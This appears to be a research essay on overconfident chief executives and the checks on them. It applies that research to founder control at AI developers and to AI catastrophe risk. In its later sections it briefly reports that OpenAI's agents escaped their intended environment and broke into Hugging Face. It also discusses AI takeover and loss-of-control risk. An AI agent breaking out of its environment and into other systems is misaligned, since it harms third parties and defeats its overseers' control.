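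Strong boards did not reduce dealmaking by chief executives whose share purchases later made money. This suggests that directors could tell justified confidence from overconfidence, although nobody knew at the time which purchases would be profitable. Strong boards seem to have prevented some bad deals by overconfident executives, but the deals these executives did make were no better than those they made under weak boards.

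The method can mistake an effect of a bad acquisition for its cause. A bad acquisition can drag down the share price for years, so an executive who buys shares after making one is more likely to lose money and be classified as overconfident. Kolasinski and Li adjusted for later share returns when they studied how investors received the deals, but this problem is hard to remove completely.

### Learning from a personal loss

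Kolasinski and Li found that after overconfident chief executives lost money on their own shares, they became less likely than the average chief executive to buy a company in another industry. Investors also no longer reacted clearly worse to their deals than to those of other chief executives.

This is surprising, because Chen, Crossland and Luo found that overconfident executives learned little from missed earnings forecasts. An executive may find a personal loss harder to explain away than a missed forecast that other people helped to prepare. If so, an overconfident executive who owns shares can learn something from a mistake, even though owning them does not deter him from making it.

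Luck could produce some of the same pattern. If researchers select executives during a bad spell, many will do better later without having learned anything. Learning from losses also doesn't help if the first big mistake destroys the company or kills people.

### Dismissing the bold and the timid

A board can also replace the chief executive. Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues (2011) argue in *CEO optimism and forced turnover* that moderate optimism usefully offsets a chief executive's caution. A board that acts for shareholders should therefore be more likely to dismiss chief executives with very low optimism, who invest too little, and those with very high optimism, who invest too much. Campbell and colleagues found this pattern in a large sample of departures.

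A board can remove overconfident chief executives without considering their optimism. If investing too much and investing too little both hurt results, a board that dismisses chief executives for poor results will tend to remove those who do either. Board independence also seems to matter. Kolasinski and Li cite an earlier version of the research in which overconfident chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs if the board was independent.

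Boards may also tolerate more overconfidence where it is more useful. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* found that a disproportionate number of overconfident chief executives worked in innovative industries and stayed in them until they retired.

### Who the directors are

*When Women Are on Boards, Male CEOs Are Less Overconfident* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,629 American companies. Male chief executives were less likely to handle their stock options in an overconfident way when women sat on the board. In the industries with the most overconfident chief executives, such as software, pharmaceuticals, coal and construction, companies with at least one woman director invested less aggressively, made better acquisitions and performed better. Companies with women directors also did better during the financial crisis, in a sample of more than 500.

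It is less clear that the women caused the difference. A modest chief executive may be more open to new kinds of directors, and a company that looks widely for directors may be better run in other ways. The benefit might also come from having directors from outside the chief executive's circle, whatever their sex.

Directors can become overconfident too. In *Board Overconfidence in Mergers & Acquisitions*, Kind and Twardawski measured directors' overconfidence by their experience of recent deals. Directors who scored higher also traded their company's shares more optimistically before a merger. If directors take credit for lucky deals as chief executives do, a board may become a weaker check just when a run of success has made the chief executive bolder.

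### Pressure from lenders

Lenders have less of this problem because they share little of the gain from a successful deal. Shee Yee Khoo and three colleagues studied how chief executives respond to credit ratings, which affect what a company pays to borrow. They summarized the research for GUBERNA, a Belgian institute for company directors.

As a company's credit rating improved, overconfident chief executives increased their acquisitions more than their peers did. They cut back when a rating agency gave the company a negative outlook, a warning that it might lower the rating. Investors welcomed the acquisitions that overconfident executives still made after such a warning.

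The threat of a downgrade by a credit rating agency can restrain a chief executive even if he thinks the agency is wrong, because his company would have to pay more for loans. But the threat has little effect on a company with plenty of cash, and agencies judge whether lenders will be repaid, so they have no particular reason to object to a project that endangers other people.

### Stricter rules for banks

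Regulators can set limits that a chief executive must obey regardless of what he or his board believes. Kassner (2023), in *Taming Overconfident CEOs Through Stricter Financial Regulation*, tested the effect of such limits on 238 American financial firms, using data from 1999 to 2019.

Before 2008, financial firms with overconfident chief executives had share prices about 17 percent more volatile than other firms, after adjusting for size, borrowing and other differences. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had no visible effect on the firms with overconfident chief executives. Kassner cites the legal scholar Brian Cheffins, who suggested that bank boards were too lenient, partly because they trusted regulators to be strict enough.

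In 2008, the government attached conditions to the public money it put into banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on large institutions. For example, banks with more than $10 billion in assets had to set up a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion had to appoint a chief risk officer. From 2008 to 2017, the extra risk at firms with overconfident chief executives disappeared. Congress eased many of the rules in 2018, and the extra risk returned over the next two years, though it was smaller than before the crisis.

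The crisis might have made all bankers more cautious even without new rules, so Kassner compared firms under the stricter rules with smaller banks and other financial firms that largely escaped them. The extra risk declined only at the strictly regulated firms, although the crisis had not hit them harder. This is good evidence that regulation contributed to the decline. But the regulated firms were much larger, and investors and the press may have watched them more closely for other reasons. Two years is also a short time to judge what happened after the rules were eased.

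Kassner studied about seven million mortgage applications and found that, before the crisis, banks with overconfident chief executives were more willing than others to lend to people who wanted large loans relative to their income. This difference vanished under the stricter rules and then reappeared, whereas the similar difference that Lai, Liu and Wang found shrank but persisted.

The rules do not seem to have made overconfident chief executives more realistic. In every period, firms classed as having one used more positive language in their annual reports than other firms, after adjustment for the firms' finances. Risk also fell at firms that kept the same overconfident chief executive through the crisis, though this result is less certain because there were fewer such firms. These executives probably took less risk because they had less freedom, which would explain why the risk came back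 so soon after the rules changed.

It is still unclear which rules had this effect. Kassner mentions risk committees and chief risk officers, but also cites research that found they had no significant effect on bank risk. Lower bonuses are another possible cause. An overconfident executive overestimates his chance of earning a bonus, so cutting it reduces his motive more than it would a realistic colleague's.

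### Checks that also stop good projects

A board that blocks bad projects will also block some good ones. For example, a chief executive might propose ten projects, each costing 100. Five would return 130 and five would return 80. If the board approves them all, shareholders gain 150 on the good ones and lose 100 on the bad ones, a net gain of 50.

A well-informed board that rejects four of the bad projects and only one of the good ones doubles the gain from 50 to 100. A less informed board that rejects four bad projects and three good ones reduces the gain to 40, so shareholders would be better off without a board. Kraft, Dickler and Withers may have found boards of the second kind, since overconfident chief executives produced few breakthroughs under powerful directors who did not understand the technology.

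A board that spent an extra month on every deal might also lose the best targets in the acquisition waves that Xu and colleagues studied.

On average, the boards in the Sarbanes-Oxley research seem to have stopped more bad projects than good ones, because companies invested less and became more valuable. If Hsieh and colleagues are right about the accounts, the gain in value was smaller than it looked. Directors may also have turned down a few very valuable ideas, and nobody can observe what those would have earned.

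If each bad project in the example also costs people outside the company 60, approving all ten leaves everyone combined 250 worse off. The clumsy board reduces that loss to 20. The outsiders who might be hurt would much prefer a clumsy board to none, even though shareholders would still prefer no board.

### When the chief executive chooses the board

Most of this evidence comes from companies whose directors could, in principle, overrule the chief executive, but a controlling founder can replace directors who try. More founders now have that power, or close to it. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that the share of American companies going public with unequal voting rights rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, Elon Musk held about 42 percent of the equity and more than 80 percent of the votes.

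Boards at these companies look much like other boards on paper, according to Adams and Ferreira. But the Sarbanes-Oxley rules may achieve less if independent directors owe their seats to the founder. A chief executive's fame can also weaken directors, even where a founder's voting power does not. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that truly independent directors may be unable to stand up to a superstar chief executive, and that even sophisticated investors failed to restrain the founders of Uber and WeWork.

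Very little research directly measures overconfidence among founders with super-voting shares. Economists have mostly studied overconfidence and voting control separately, so the best available evidence is indirect.

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* found that the further insiders' votes exceeded their economic stake, the more likely managers were to make acquisitions that hurt shareholders. As that gap widened, chief executives also earned more, and investment in plant and equipment added less value. The study attributes these results to self-interest. High pay fits that explanation well, but overconfidence could also explain the bad acquisitions, and the study does not separate the two.

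The most reassuring evidence concerns how long chief executives keep their jobs. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) followed American companies that had venture capital backing and went public between 2002 and 2020. After going public, the typical chief executive lasted 5.6 years at companies with super-voting shares and 4.4 years at similar companies without them. The difference arose because buyers acquired more of the companies without super-voting shares. Excluding those acquisitions, chief executives lasted about equally long at both kinds of company.

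Chief executives also seemed to lose their jobs over poor performance about equally often at companies with and without super-voting shares. Aran and colleagues estimated that 66 percent of departures at companies with such shares would not have happened if the company had done well, compared with 59 percent at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The link between performance and departures did not depend on how many votes the chief executive held when the company went public.

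Founders may therefore be easier to remove than their votes suggest, perhaps because investors, lenders and senior employees can make staying on unpleasant. But leaving the top job doesn't always mean giving up control. Logan Green and his co-founder together held about 48 percent of the votes at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Green stepped down as chief executive four years after Lyft went public, and became chairman. Mark Zuckerberg still has voting control of Meta more than a decade after it went public.

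A founder can also be replaced through a sale of the company, and some theorists think super-voting shares make a sale easier. A rival who wants control needs to buy only the founder's block of shares, so the two have a smaller sum to negotiate. This might help even when the founder is overconfident. Suppose he believes his company is worth 150 under his management, when it is actually worth 100, and a rival could make it worth 120. If control takes 51 percent of the shares, he wants about 76 for a stake that the rival values at 61. If 10 percent is enough, he wants 15 for a stake that the rival values at 12. A rival who wanted to run the company for its own sake might pay the extra 3. However, in the record of actual sales that Aran and colleagues compiled, companies with super-voting shares were acquired less often.

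Defenders of founder control argue that investors may lose faith halfway through a good long-term plan. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2026) describes a trade-off in which secure control encourages founders to invest in the company but also makes it easier for them to run it at other shareholders' expense. Adams and Ferreira judge the evidence inconclusive on whether super-voting shares raise or lower company value. They also point out that any arrangement that protects founders with a sound vision protects mistaken founders too.

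One compromise is to let founders keep their extra votes for a fixed number of years. Aran and colleagues cite research in which companies with super-voting shares were often worth more than similar companies in the first years after going public, but this advantage tended to fade as they matured. An expiry date would keep much of the early benefit, but it would not restrain a founder who makes his worst mistake before the votes expire. Investors would not restrain him either if the project that endangers other people is also driving up the share price.

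## What the evidence predicts about founders who control AI developers

Some companies building the most capable AI systems have founders whom nobody can outvote. If such a founder misjudges how dangerous his company's systems are, people all over the world could be harmed, possibly including him. The research on overconfident chief executives mostly concerns ordinary business risks, so it supports some predictions about these founders much better than others.

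### Who controls the leading developers

Elon Musk has the most secure position. SpaceX, which he founded and runs, merged with his AI company xAI before going public in 2026. He held 85.1 percent of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). According to the amended filing, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, he can choose the whole board as long as he keeps a majority of the votes. Only holders of the super-voting shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls those shares. As critics pointed out in a letter that Fortune (2026) described, he can lose these jobs only if he votes against himself.

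Meta also has a controlling founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a professional CEO, Sundar Pichai. But Fortune (2026) lists Alphabet among the companies with super-voting shares, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's. They could protect a CEO they trusted or help dismiss one they didn't.

OpenAI's board can dismiss Sam Altman, a co-founder of the company. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left.

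Anthropic divides control between its seven co-founders and a trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held jointly by the founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

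Amodei cannot cast the founders' votes alone. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote follows the split among public shareholders. That share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors chosen by the trust could therefore dismiss Amodei. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

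### What the research predicts

The best-supported prediction is that founders will spend more on research than hired chief executives would, as Fahlenbrach found at large American companies. At an AI developer, though, the purpose of the research matters, because the extra money could pay for tests of whether a system obeys its operators or for a more powerful system that nobody knows how to test.

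Current spending doesn't show much about founder control. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending on computing in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. But Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic, whose founders share power with a trust, has committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

Founders will probably also produce a wider spread of results. The evidence is moderately good for commercial results, since founder-led companies had more volatile share prices, though partly because they were younger and in riskier industries. The evidence is weak for accidents, because a founder whose company has a volatile share price might take risks with new products and still be strict about safety.

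Overconfident leaders also tend to respond slowly to corrective feedback. Chen, Crossland and Luo found this in companies' earnings forecasts, where executives see their mistakes every few months. A founder who underrates the risk of an AI catastrophe may get no clear evidence of the mistake until it is too late to prevent one.

Suppose a leader believes each major new system carries either a 1 percent or a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and considers the two figures equally likely. His company then builds ten systems without a catastrophe. The chance of such a run is 90 percent if the lower figure is right and 60 percent if the higher one is. Ten safe systems should therefore raise his confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to 60 percent. If the higher figure was right, building those systems carried a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

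Near misses are more useful. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its work on more advanced models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. An overconfident leader might have taken the episode as proof that his staff could handle an escape.

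Overconfident founders may overestimate their ability to manage danger. This is the most important prediction, but it has the least evidence. Stockton Rush made this mistake at OceanGate, but that is a single case, and the experiments on power and advice mostly used students. No large study has compared how founders and hired managers judge the risk of a deadly accident.

These predictions describe averages across many companies, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. A founder who is unusually careful, or whose colleagues are unusually good at changing his mind, could easily differ from the average.

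### When the founder would suffer too

A banker who makes risky loans with insured deposits can leave much of the loss to the insurer, but a founder whose AI system killed most of humanity would probably die too. This gives him a strong reason to avoid the catastrophe, but that reason only helps if he knows how likely the catastrophe is.

Suppose a new AI system would benefit each person, including the founder, by 2 if it went well and harm each person by 100 if it caused a catastrophe. The founder believes the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, so he expects a gain of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98 and goes ahead. The true risk is 5 percent, which makes the average result 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1, so his decision is bad for him as well as for everyone else.

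The system is worth building only if the risk of catastrophe is below about 2 percent. A founder who knew the true risk would stop out of self-interest, because the catastrophe would harm him too. If it harmed only other people, a selfish founder would go ahead even if he knew the risk. Sharing in the catastrophe therefore restrains a founder only if he doesn't underestimate the danger.

The founder's interests also only partly match everyone else's, because success may bring him wealth, fame or power that others don't get. If these are worth another 10 to him, he gains 12 when the system works, and he will go ahead if he thinks the risk is below about 11 percent. So he would build the system even if he knew the risk was 5 percent.

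Legal liability cannot fill this gap. Zuckerberg argued in September 2026 that AI companies face "significant liability" and so already have reason to prevent harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Liability does give a company good reason to prevent harm it could pay for, but a company worth $2 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A founder who thinks the risk is 1 percent when it is 5 percent will also underestimate the expected liability by a factor of five.

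A catastrophe on this scale would also leave no gains elsewhere to offset the loss, and few people to learn from it.

However, a founder who would suffer from the catastrophe himself has much more reason to stop if someone can persuade him that the risk is higher than he thought than someone who profits from a danger to others, who may ignore the evidence even when he believes it.

### The most optimistic developer decides

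Several developers acting separately can take more risk than most of them think wise, even if none is overconfident. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, it happens if even one of them thinks it beneficial, so the decision depends on the most optimistic estimate. Roll's winning bidder makes a similar mistake, overpaying for a company because his estimate of its value is the highest.

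In the model, each person's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1. Each person has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. The chance that somebody takes it rises to 29 percent with two people, about 50 percent with four and 82 percent with ten.

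Overconfidence makes this worse. If one of four developers has a founder whose estimates are too high by 1 on average, he has a 50 percent chance of judging the action beneficial. The chance that at least one of the four goes ahead rises from 50 to 70 percent. If his board stopped him altogether, that chance would fall only to 40 percent, because the other three could still make the same mistake. Restraining one founder helps, but much less than it would if his company were the only one able to act.

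These figures assume the errors are independent. AI developers read much of the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors probably overlap. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance that at least one of four developers acts would be no higher than for a single developer, although all four could be wrong at once.

People can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to one another if each requires a higher estimate of an action's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two people, and above 1 if there are four. A founder who thinks his estimate is much more accurate than everyone else's will see little need to raise his threshold, so overprecision could be as dangerous as excessive optimism.

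The developers could also vote and follow the majority. Bostrom and colleagues note that such a vote might be skewed, because people who thought the action harmful may never have developed the ability to take it. Someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds it, so a vote among developers would leave out many of the people with the most serious doubts.

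The curse works in reverse when one person can spoil an agreement. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Zuckerberg replied that each company was responsible for its own safety. Forlini compares the result to a chain with a weak link, since the others may speed up again for fear that Meta will overtake them. Zuckerberg might have refused because he judged the danger differently or because he saw a commercial advantage, and we can't tell which from his refusal alone.

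History offers some support for people who act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly favor conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.

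Societies have also recovered from most past mistakes. Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Australians could still study the damage and try to control the rabbits. History includes no mistake that killed everyone, so it is a poor guide to whether people should risk one.

### Leaders who warn of catastrophe

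The leaders of AI companies often sound far more worried than the founder who puts the risk at 1 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Musk has put the risk of human extinction as high as 20 percent, and that Amodei saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". In September 2026, Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he and Altman both called for a slowdown. Altman told Axios that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters" (*Here's how AI could kill us all*).

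These statements count against the idea that AI leaders simply underrate the danger, but they don't show that the leaders judge it correctly. Some people use such percentages for the chance of human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over AI. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, calls all such estimates wild guesses. Since nobody knows the true risk, we can't measure how far off these leaders are.

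Public warnings may also differ from private beliefs. Some observers dismissed warnings from Anthropic's staff as marketing ahead of the company's share sale. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

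Even a leader who fears AI can be overconfident if he overestimates how much safer it will be if his own company builds it. Suppose four leaders each think there is a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if a rival builds a very powerful system first, but only a 10 percent chance if their own company does. Each can conclude that joining the race makes the world safer. They cannot all be right, because each considers the other three more dangerous. If the real risk is 25 percent whoever wins, and racing adds 5 points by leaving less time for testing, their efforts to reduce the risk have raised it to 30 percent.

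This error is overplacement, which Cooper and colleagues found among new business owners. It also resembles the reference group neglect in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, because each leader overlooks that his rivals joined the race for the same reason.

Moore and Healy's work on hard tasks, however, suggests that AI leaders who think controlling very capable systems is hard for everyone may overrate their chance of success without thinking they are safer than their rivals.

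One of the four leaders might also be right that his company is safer. It could then matter a great deal who builds the system first, whereas the unilateralist's curse assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Settling the disagreement would depend on whether outsiders can verify one company's claim to be safer or must rely on its founder's word.

Researchers do not seem to have directly measured overconfidence in the leaders of AI developers. Stock holdings would be a poor measure. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company, so whether they sell or keep shares would reveal little about what they expect. A better test would be to have leaders forecast safety incidents at their own companies and at rivals, then compare the forecasts with what happened. Leaders who repeatedly predicted too few incidents at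 their own companies and too many at rivals would be overplacing themselves.

### Competition and shareholders

Competition may push any chief executive to move quickly, even one who judges the danger well. Axios reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry accepting them.

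According to Mowshowitz's description of Anthropic's filing, the company's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A hired manager with accurate beliefs would face the same competitive pressure and might choose the same plan.

The companies' conduct so far does not closely track whether a founder controls them. Musk and Zuckerberg are both secure in their jobs, yet Musk supported Amodei's proposal and Zuckerberg rejected it. Supporting a joint slowdown commits a company to little until rivals agree to one, so these statements are weak evidence of what either man would do.

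Taking power away from founders might not produce more caution, because it would often give more power to shareholders, who may want the company to move faster. A shareholder with $10,000 in a company can lose only that much if it fails, even if the company causes far greater damage to other people. The shareholder would also suffer in a worldwide catastrophe, but may reasonably think that one vote has almost no effect on whether it happens. Axios reports that shareholders and investors are pressing AI companies to build quickly, and that going public may add to the pressure.

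Investors have had little financial reason to insist on equal votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after going public, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may reflect which companies can persuade investors to accept unequal votes. Share returns also reflect harm to other people only if investors expect the company to pay for it.

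A founder with secure control can also disappoint shareholders without being dismissed. Zuckerberg says that Meta delayed Muse, its AI agent, for several months to make it safe. A chief executive whose job depended on the next quarter's results might have found it harder to delay. But OpenAI, whose chief executive can be dismissed, also paused some of its work after the attack on Hugging Face, so secure control isn't necessary for caution.

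A founder with secure control can stop development against investors' wishes or continue it over everyone else's objections. Outsiders may be safer with him than with an ordinary board that fears its shareholders, provided he judges the danger well. But if he badly underrates it, there may be nobody inside the company who can prevent his mistake.

### Which checks would stop a mistaken leader

A sincere but mistaken leader will stop if someone changes his mind or has the power to overrule him. Some checks that AI developers adopted in 2026 mainly provide information, while others take part of the decision away from the chief executive.

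In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other developers do not, but considers its other proposals for slowing AI development worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them.

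An outside evaluator's estimate could stop the founder in the earlier example, who believed the risk was 1 percent and would build the system if he thought it was below about 2 percent. Suppose an evaluator correctly tells him that the risk is 5 percent. The students in See and colleagues' research moved their estimates 45 percent of the way towards good advice. If the founder did the same, he would raise his estimate to 2.8 percent and stop. If power made him less willing to listen and he moved only 20 percent of the way, he would raise it to 1.8 percent and go ahead.

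Evaluators with permanent access are more useful than a consultant who visits once, because they can notice warnings that nobody passes on to the chief executive. They can also inform people outside the company. But they are much less likely to prevent a mistake if only the founder can act on what they find.

Another recent check is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI described its use of safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. Writing one forces a company to state its assumptions, which makes mistakes easier to find. But a leader who believes his system is safe will probably find even a weak case convincing, so someone who doesn't share his confidence needs to judge it.

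At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. But the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety standards. The committee would be able to stop a mistaken leader because it does not need his agreement. Its members include Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's alignment work (research on making AI systems do what people intend), who joined in September 2026. He has warned that people will probably lose control of superintelligent AI permanently if they build it without better alignment.

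The power to halt a release has limits. A system can do damage before anyone decides to release it, as happened when agents escaped from a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, which may make it harder for them to give up large profits. However, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the commercial board without a vote.

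Anthropic's trust has broader power, since the directors it elects could dismiss a chief executive. Its members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a physicist and the head of a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Kraft, Dickler and Withers's findings on powerful boards without expertise are a concern here, because trustees without technical knowledge may struggle to tell a real danger from an exaggerated one.

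Few companies have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors, and their record is discouraging. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School examined such companies, and Fortune's (2026) account of their paper counts only three. One had ended in failure, one had gone through a breakdown, and the third, Anthropic, had just filed to go public. Three companies are too few to predict whether Anthropic's trust will work, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that a legal right to dismiss a founder may not be enough to remove him if employees and investors want him back.

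Employees can also act as a check. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him while staying at the company, and said the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10 percent.

A resignation can alert the public and regulators, but it may leave a mistaken leader with fewer people to correct him. Suppose five of a company's ten senior researchers put the risk of a project at 2 percent and the other five put it at 8 percent, an average of 5 percent. If four of the more worried researchers resign, the average among those who remain falls to 3 percent, although the project is no safer. Researchers who stay can keep raising their concerns inside the company, unless the leader fires them, as happened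 at OceanGate.

Even a perfect check at one company would not solve the unilateralist's curse, because a rival could still go ahead with a dangerous project. A rule that binds every developer would address both unchecked control and the curse. Stricter financial regulation seems to have reduced risk at banks without making their overconfident chief executives more realistic, so a limit on dangerous AI projects might work even if founders thought it foolish.

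But a national rule binds only developers in that country. Bostrom and colleagues warn that following national laws can create a new version of the curse, in which the most optimistic government decides. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in September 2026, arguing that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't. An effective limit would therefore need agreement between governments and a way for each to check that the others were complying.
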